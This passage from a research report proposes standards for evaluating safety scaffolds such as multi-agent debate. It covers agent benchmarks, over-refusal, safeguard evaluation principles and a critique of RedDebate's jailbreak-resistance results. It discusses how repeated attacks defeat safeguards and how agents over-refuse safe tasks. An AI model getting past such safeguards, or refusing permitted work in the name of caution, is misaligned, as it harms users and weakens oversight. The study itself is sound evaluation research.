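The differences between designs partly reflect competence. On 50 long tasks, each with a safety condition such as turning off the stove soon after using it, agents safely completed between 2% and 70%. CoELA had the lowest score, but it completed only two tasks, safely or otherwise. Comparing two competent designs is more informative. Lota-Bench and KARMA completed similar shares of the tasks (77% and 81%), but about 64% of Lota-Bench's completed tasks were safe, compared with about 86% of KARMA's. KARMA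 has a memory module, which would plausibly help an agent remember the stove. The size of the difference in safety is uncertain because each design completed only about 40 tasks.

Adding a safety check was less successful. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 inspect each planned step and stop the robot if the step looked dangerous. The check blocked some hazardous actions, but it also rejected many safe tasks and had almost no effect on long tasks. *SafeMind* (2025) reports that its scaffold, which has dedicated safety modules, refused far more of the benchmark's hazardous tasks than earlier designs. Its results on safe tasks matter just as much, because the GPT-4 check rejected many of those too.

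### Safety instructions for agents

A sentence in the system prompt is the easiest safety measure to add, and it often has some effect on agents. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), an instruction to prioritise user safety raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of safe behaviour at the start of a conversation from 23.6% to 60.6%. The rate for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 5.7% to 14.8%.

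The conversation's history had an even larger effect on the smaller model. Given the same safety instruction, that model behaved safely 87.4% of the time when the conversation contained a long record of earlier agent activity. The history made almost no difference for Qwen3.5-9B, which started at 78.6%. Testing an agent only on its first task could therefore underestimate how safely some models behave later. Scaffolds that start each worker with an empty history may also be less safe, but that would need its own test.

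*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that explicit warnings reduced unsafe actions for most models, but the size of the reduction varied with the model and the type of risk. Instructions that sound protective can have no effect, like the prohibited-reasoning block in the chart-reading experiment. A higher rate of safe behaviour may only mean that the agent has become more reluctant to act, as happened with refusals in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study. To check for this, an experimenter has to give the agent legitimate tasks under the same instruction.

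An agent's actions also need to be scored separately from its words. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports in its subtitle that "text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety". Its design is a useful model for testing prompts, because it ran every scenario under three system prompts: a neutral one, one with an added instruction to check that each action is authorised, and one with an added instruction to use tools freely. The last condition matters because many scaffolds encourage tool use to improve task success, which may make a model more likely to take unsafe actions.

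### What to measure together

An experimenter should report harm, over-refusal and task success for each combination of model and scaffold, because a gain in one can come from a loss in another. The experimenter should also report separately the combination with the largest fall in score and the one with the lowest score, since either could be called the worst. In Gringras's experiment, Opus with map-reduce had the largest fall (15.5 points), but DeepSeek with map-reduce had the lowest score (about 55%, compared with about 70% for Opus).

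The worst result is usually due partly to bad luck. Six models and three scaffolds make 18 combinations. If all 18 were equally safe and equally well measured, the lowest would still score about 1.8 standard errors below the average. Running the worst combination again on new questions shows how much of the deficit remains.

| Outcome | What to report | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unsafe responses and actions, separately for each kind of harm, with an upper bound when there are no failures | Treating a good average, or a short run without failures, as proof of safety |
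| Over-refusal | Refusals and needless "unknown" answers on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones | Rewarding a scaffold that refuses everything |
| Task success | Completed legitimate tasks, along with blank and cut-off answers | Mistaking incompetence for caution |
| Worst model–scaffold pair | The lowest score and the largest fall, both repeated on new questions | Deploying a combination whose failures the average conceals |

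## The standard of evidence for safety-relevant scaffolds

A developer who has measured harm, over-refusal and task success still has to decide whether the results are good enough to act on. Clinical psychologists have faced the same decision since the early 1990s, when a division of the American Psychological Association began listing therapies supported by research. The division needed a rule for what counts as support, and psychologists have argued about that rule ever since.

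### The criteria for therapies

The best-known version comes from Chambless and Hollon (1998), in *Defining Empirically Supported Therapies*. A therapy can earn one of three labels.

| Label | What the therapy has to beat | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly efficacious | No treatment, a placebo or another treatment | One, or several by the same team |
| Efficacious | No treatment, a placebo or another treatment | At least two, by independent teams |
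| Efficacious and specific | A placebo or a bona fide rival | At least two, by independent teams |

A therapy can also qualify for either of the first two labels by matching an established treatment in a large enough trial. Every trial needs a treatment manual or an equally clear description, a defined group of patients, reliable measures and a sound analysis. A label applies only to the problem studied in the trials, so a therapy can be efficacious for panic and unproven for depression. When results conflict, the better-designed trials count for more. If the evidence is still inconsistent, the therapy gets no label until someone can explain why.

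The middle label, "efficacious", requires no evidence about why a therapy works. Chambless and Hollon argued that a treatment that works "for whatever reason" is probably worth offering to patients if independent groups can repeat the result. By this standard, multi-agent debate would be efficacious on some reasoning tests, because separate teams found that it beat a single answer. It would not qualify as "efficacious and specific", because it usually failed to beat a vote among several answers.

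### Objections to the list

Tolin, McKay and colleagues (2015), in *Empirically Supported Treatment*, called the two-trial rule an unacceptably low bar. They wrote that a therapy could earn the top label with two favourable trials, even if it did no better than a placebo in five others and worse in ten. This criticism is unfair, because under the 1998 criteria a therapy gets no label when most of the well-controlled evidence is against it. But a reviewer who starts by looking for two good trials may well stop after finding them.

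The allowance for ties is a more serious weakness. Chambless and Hollon accepted two treatments as equivalent in a trial with only 25 to 30 patients per group, provided that the new treatment was not significantly worse and the data showed no trend against it. If two treatments have the same average outcome in a trial with 30 patients per group, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.42 to 0.42 standard deviations. The established treatment could therefore be better by much more than the 0.24 that Cuijpers and colleagues consider important for patients with depression. Chambless and Hollon knew that the rule was a compromise and recommended proper equivalence tests, which therapy researchers hardly used at the time.

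Other critics objected to listing whole packages. CBT for fibromyalgia, a chronic pain disorder, was listed as a package of ten parts, from relaxation and sleep hygiene to communication skills. The listing doesn't help a therapist decide which of the ten to keep. As Borkovec and Castonguay (1998) explain, even beating a placebo shows only that something in the therapy adds to the effect of a general therapeutic relationship, without identifying what it is.

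Tolin and colleagues also objected that a therapy could qualify for the list by reducing symptoms, even if patients still couldn't work or keep up friendships, and without being tested in an ordinary clinic. They proposed that a committee grade each therapy using systematic reviews, normally no more than two years old, of all the trials. A "very strong" recommendation would need high-quality evidence of a meaningful improvement in both symptoms and daily functioning that lasted at least three months after treatment, with little harm and at a reasonable cost. It would also need at least one good study outside a research setting. A "strong" recommendation would need moderate- to high-quality evidence of improvement in either symptoms or functioning, and a "weak" one could rest on poor evidence or a doubtful benefit.

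Under this plan, the committee may raise or lower a therapy's grade based on the evidence for its claimed mechanism, but Tolin and colleagues found no way to make this a fixed rule. Chambless (2015) welcomed the plan in *Bringing Identification of Empirically Supported Treatments Into the 21st Century* and asked for more precise definitions, for example of which study designs should count as evidence from ordinary practice.

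### What institutions ask of AI safeguards

The nearest official equivalent for AI concerns misuse safeguards, the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, who might try to get past them, and what the developer is assuming.
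2. Describe the planned safeguards, including those that block harmful outputs, those that keep dangerous users out, and those that keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Collect evidence that they are sufficient, such as attacks by hired testers, and have third parties gather or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because attackers find new methods.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify deployment, and share the reasoning with outsiders for criticism.

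These steps are stricter than the 1998 therapy criteria in one way, because they require scheduled retests. But they establish only whether a whole system meets its requirements, which it can do even if one of its safeguards does nothing. If a filter blocks every dangerous request, a debate scaffold behind it will seem to have a perfect record. The institute allows developers to test safeguards together or individually, but its summary of the steps doesn't require a matched control.

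The institute followed this in May 2025 with *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which presents an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. There is still no agreement on what such an argument needs. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them between models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. The joint guidance that government institutes published in July 2026 helps with the statistics, but statistics alone don't settle how much evidence is enough.

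Developers increasingly rely on several safeguards at once. The second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) calls this defence-in-depth and says it is meant to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails. How well it works depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same requests. Suppose a filter and a scaffold each let through 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, 1% of harmful requests get past both, but if they fail on all the same requests, 10% do. Testing each safeguard separately would show a 10% failure rate in either case.

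Gringras asks developers to test, at a minimum, every combination of model and scaffold they deploy. Scaffolding had opposite effects on different models in the experiment, which is a good argument for this. Gringras also advises against deciding whether to deploy based on a single overall safety score. The estimated reliability of such a score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. This interval is too wide to show that overall scores are useless, but nobody should rely on one until better data narrow the interval. Gringras also calls for an independent replication.

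### Does the reason matter?

Chambless and Hollon think a treatment that works is worth using whatever the reason, and this view has an obvious appeal for AI. Suppose a scaffold reduces harmful answers from 4% to 2% with one model, two teams confirm the result, and a developer deploys exactly what they tested. Users benefit whether the cause is the agents' exchange of arguments or a sentence about safety in their prompts, and waiting for an explanation would leave users with the higher rate. Therapists also use treatments without knowing why they work. Tolin and colleagues note that the mechanism of prolonged exposure, a well-studied treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, remains unclear.

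The opposing view is that it matters why a scaffold works when part of it is expensive, when someone moves it to another model, or when a company uses its name as an assurance of safety. Expense does matter, because if the sentence about safety produces the whole improvement, the developer is paying for a debate that adds nothing. Chambless and Hollon themselves noted that if behavioural activation alone works as well as full CBT, more therapists could learn to deliver it. But a matched control is enough to show whether the debate helps. If one agent with the same sentence does as well, the developer can drop the debate without knowing why the sentence works.

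A developer who moves a scaffold to another model has to test it again, even if they know its active ingredient. Hu and colleagues identified the active part of their chart-reading prompt, but it still helped much less with breast X-rays than with letters. Knowing the ingredient does make the retest easier to design and a failure easier to diagnose. Someone who knows the ingredient can also make sure that it is kept, and will notice if, say, a new version drops the answer options from the workers' prompts.

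I think the argument about assurance is the strongest of the three.

A company that advertises agents that "debate for safety" is claiming that the debate itself makes the agents safer. Customers may relax their other checks because of this claim, and they will also rely on it in situations that nobody has tested. Evidence that a whole package works does not justify advertising one of its parts, which may add as little as the protective-sounding block in the chart-reading prompt.

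Why a scaffold works also matters when the failure it is meant to prevent is too rare to measure. By the rule of three, showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without one. A developer who can't run that many has to extrapolate from milder or more common failures, and the extrapolation is little better than a guess without some evidence of what prevents the failures.

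Evidence that the whole package works is enough when the developer deploys exactly what was tested and can measure the harm directly, which is true of much ordinary use. Evidence about why it works becomes more important as the harm becomes rarer and more serious, and as people start to rely on the scaffold's name.

### A graded standard

The standard in the table is this report's proposal, not an official rule. It has three levels. The first, exploratory use, is a trial in which people check the results and mistakes are easy to reverse. At the second, the developer relies on the scaffold as one safeguard among several. At the third, the developer relies on it to prevent severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon.

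| | Exploratory use | One safeguard among several | Preventing severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The same model without the scaffold | A matched control with at least the same budget, and the other safeguards switched on in both arms | The same, plus a version with a look-alike in place of the claimed ingredient, and attacks by skilled testers |
| Independent replication | None, but the developer publishes the prompts and results | One team with no stake in the scaffold, using new test questions | Two such teams, at least one of which tries to defeat the scaffold |
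| Models covered | The model in use | Every model in use, with separate results for each | The exact versions and settings in use |
| Margin | Rule out a rise of 5 points in unsafe responses, and a loss of 5 points in helpfulness or task success | A benefit whose 95% interval excludes zero, and a loss of less than 2 points in helpfulness and task success | An upper limit on the failure rate, fixed in advance according to the harm |
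| Retest | After a change of model, and within 12 months | After any change to the model, scaffold or other safeguards, and within 6 months | Before any such change takes effect, and within 3 months |

The margins and dates are matters of judgement, and a developer with good reasons could choose others before collecting the data. The dates allow much less time than the two years Tolin and colleagues allow for a systematic review, because developers replace models within months.

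The first level is meant to be easy to reach. If the scaffold changes the outcome on 10% of questions and has no effect on average, about 250 questions can rule out a 5-point rise in unsafe responses with 80% power. Ruling out a 5-point loss of helpfulness also takes about 250 harmless requests. A scaffold that passes might still do no good, but the test gives the people checking its work some protection against a scaffold that does much harm.

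At the second level, the developer tests the scaffold with the other safeguards on to find out what it adds to them. This added benefit is a simple effect in the sense used for dismantling studies, and it can be close to zero even for a scaffold that works well alone.

The third level needs attackers as well as large samples, because a low average failure rate offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If a scaffold fails on 0.1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker will do better by learning from each failure. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on a scaffold as the only barrier to severe harm, even if it passes every test in the table.

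### Cost and speed

One objection is that few developers can afford all this. Hu and colleagues priced a minimal trial at about 15 US dollars, or 10 cents a call, but it has only 30 calls per arm. If each call produces one right or wrong answer and accuracy is around 75%, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about 31 percentage points or more. That is enough to catch a disastrous prompt, but not to meet any of the margins in the table. Hu and colleagues' own trials were more informative because each call covered 61 letters.

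The price of 10 cents a call gives a rough idea of what the higher levels would cost. Suppose a debate and its matched control each use nine calls per question. Detecting a 2-point benefit takes about 1,960 harmful requests, and ruling out a 2-point loss of helpfulness takes about 1,550 harmless ones, again assuming the arms disagree on 10% of requests. The two arms together need about 63,000 calls, which cost roughly $6,300 per model. An independent replication doubles that. For the third level, showing a failure rate below 0.01% takes 30,000 trials without a failure. Those trials would cost $27,000 for the debate arm alone, and skilled attackers would add a good deal more.

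These sums are small for a company that relies on a scaffold to protect many users, but large for a student with a new idea. The student needs only the first level, and a company that wants to rely on the idea can pay for the rest. Long agent tasks cost more per trial. One of the agent runs described earlier cost about $2.50 per task, so 2,000 tasks would cost about $5,000 per arm.

A second objection, that a model will be obsolete before anyone finishes testing it, applies more to publication than to the trials themselves. Hu and colleagues ran theirs over about two weeks, spreading them out so that a temporary fault in the service would matter less. Once a developer has written the prompts, controls and scoring program, repeating the comparison on a new model takes mostly computer time. The developer can run it before every update, as programmers do with software tests.

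The parts that depend on people are slower. An outside team can't repeat its work every time a provider changes a model, and attackers need time to learn how a new version fails. As a reasonable compromise, the scaffold could keep its level provisionally if the automated comparison still meets the margin, and drop a level if it doesn't or if the outside work is overdue. At the third level, the model change would have to wait. Some of the test questions also have to be new each time, since the old ones may be in a later model's training data.

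### Applying the standard to RedDebate

In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) claim that debate makes models' answers safer than self-critique does, even when both produce the same amount of text. In their scaffold, three different models respond to a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, read one another's responses, and revise their own over three rounds. A separate model, LlamaGuard, classifies each response as safe or unsafe. If any is unsafe, another model writes a lesson about what went wrong, and the scaffold stores it in a memory for later debates. In the version that did best without this memory, GPT-4o-mini also asks the debaters probing questions.

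One form of memory retrieves relevant written lessons and adds them to the prompt. Another trains the models on the lessons, and a third turns the lessons into guardrails, which are rules that reject a request before the debaters see it.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses for two groups of three small open models. HarmBench contains direct requests for harmful content, and CoSafe contains conversations that lead up to such a request less directly. The self-critique agents revised their answers using rules written by people.

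| Method | HarmBench, first trio | HarmBench, second trio | CoSafe, first trio | CoSafe, second trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.7 | 44.4 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Self-revision without rules | 32.9 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Debate | 28.8 | 34.7 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0 | 28.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Self-critique with written rules | 15.4 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Debate with a questioner and written lessons | 15.2 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
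| Debate with a questioner and guardrails | 3.6 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Asad and colleagues controlled for more than most inventors of techniques do. Self-revision is a good matched control for plain debate because the agents revise as often but never see one another's answers. On HarmBench, self-revision accounts for 5.8 of the 9.9 points that debate gained over a single answer in the first trio, and 7.4 of the 9.7 points in the second. Seeing one another's answers may account for the remaining 2 to 4 points.

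Self-critique produced about 35% fewer tokens per turn than debate, so they also gave it extra revisions until the total output was about the same. It still did worse, and for some models extra revisions temporarily made the answers less safe. Taking more independent samples didn't help much either. With the second trio, an average of 42.7% of responses were unsafe when each model gave five independent answers, compared with 28.9% for debate with a questioner.

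The table does not fully support the main claim, however. On HarmBench, self-critique was safer than debate without memory, by 5.6 points in the first trio and 20.6 in the second. Debate overtook it only after gaining a memory of past mistakes, and with written lessons its lead in the first trio was just 0.2 points. The HarmBench comparison that favours debate is therefore between debate with learned lessons and self-critique with fixed rules, which can't separate the effect of debating from that of learning. On CoSafe, debate did better than self-critique even without memory, so the exchange or the questions may help more with indirect requests. But self-critique did worse than a single answer on CoSafe, so it is a weak comparison.

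Another experiment by Asad and colleagues comes close to a factorial design. They varied the number of rounds in the first trio's debates on HarmBench, with and without written lessons. In a one-round debate, no model receives another model's answer.

| | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 36.8% | 28.9% |
| Written lessons | 16.5% | 11.7% |

The lessons reduced unsafe responses by 20.3 points without any exchange between agents, while two further rounds reduced them by 7.9 points without the lessons and 4.8 with them. The figures for the further rounds understate their effect because the three-round percentages include first answers. If the first answers were as unsafe as in the one-round runs, the rate in the later rounds was about 25% without lessons and 9% with them. Even on that estimate, the lessons reduced unsafe responses more than the debate did. The gain from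 extra rounds is also unreliable when the agents have lessons. Debates of four and five rounds produced 18.0% and 18.4% unsafe responses, more than a single round did.

A test on new benchmarks supports the same conclusion. Asad and colleagues gave one model, Qwen, the lessons from earlier HarmBench debates and had it answer once, without a debate. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that try to trick models into unsafe answers, its rate of unsafe responses fell from 41.5% to 6.5%.

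The evidence for the questioner has a similar gap. Adding it improved on plain debate by 5.8 to 7.8 points on HarmBench, but no condition gave the same questions to an agent working alone. Asad and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a small Llama model to check whether the benefit depended on a stronger model's guidance. Unsafe responses from Gemma and Qwen fell steeply over the three rounds, but those from a small version of DeepSeek R1 fell only from 66.8% to 57.9%. All nine percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 202, so this check probably used about half of the 400 prompts and isn't directly comparable with the main results.

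The scoring could also be biased. LlamaGuard selected which responses should produce a lesson and also scored the final results, so the agents may have learned to satisfy LlamaGuard in particular. It agreed with human labels on 87% of 315 responses, but a 13% error rate could hide or create a difference of a few points if the errors are more common for one method.

Tests on harmless requests are partly reassuring. The share of harmless XSTest requests that agents answered changed by less than one percentage point with written lessons and usually rose with guardrails. Combining written lessons with training on them lowered the share by 14.0 points for Mistral and 8.0 for Phi. These tests covered agents with memory but not complete debates, so debating could still make the agents more reluctant to help.

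RedDebate with written lessons or guardrails is close to meeting the first level of the graded standard for the models tested. It mainly needs a trial of the complete scaffold on about 250 harmless requests. It is much further from the second level, which requires a matched control with the same memory and a replication by a team with no stake in debate. In an experiment with three much larger models, including Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, unsafe responses became rare by the third round. The experiment had no self-revision control, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from debating.

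A trial with six conditions would settle the main question. It would cross two ways of revising an answer, debate and self-critique, with three kinds of memory: none, lessons from single agents' mistakes, and lessons from debates. Both methods would use the same written rules and the same questioner, if any, and generate the same number of tokens. The experimenters would freeze each memory before the test and use about 2,000 new harmful prompts along with harmless ones. Human raters, or a model other than LlamaGuard, would score only the final answers, without knowing which method produced them. At nine calls per debate, the six conditions would need roughly 108,000 calls for each trio, less than twice the number of responses Gringras collected.

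The main comparison would be between debate and self-critique when both use the lessons from debates. If debate produces safer answers, its inventors are right that the exchange itself improves safety, and users have a reason to use it on every question. If the two methods tie but lessons from debates work better than lessons from single agents, debate is a good way to find a model's weaknesses before release, and the deployed model can answer alone. The existing results fit this second outcome better than the first. They fit about as well with a third outcome, in which the lessons help equally wherever they come from and the scaffold doesn't need debate.
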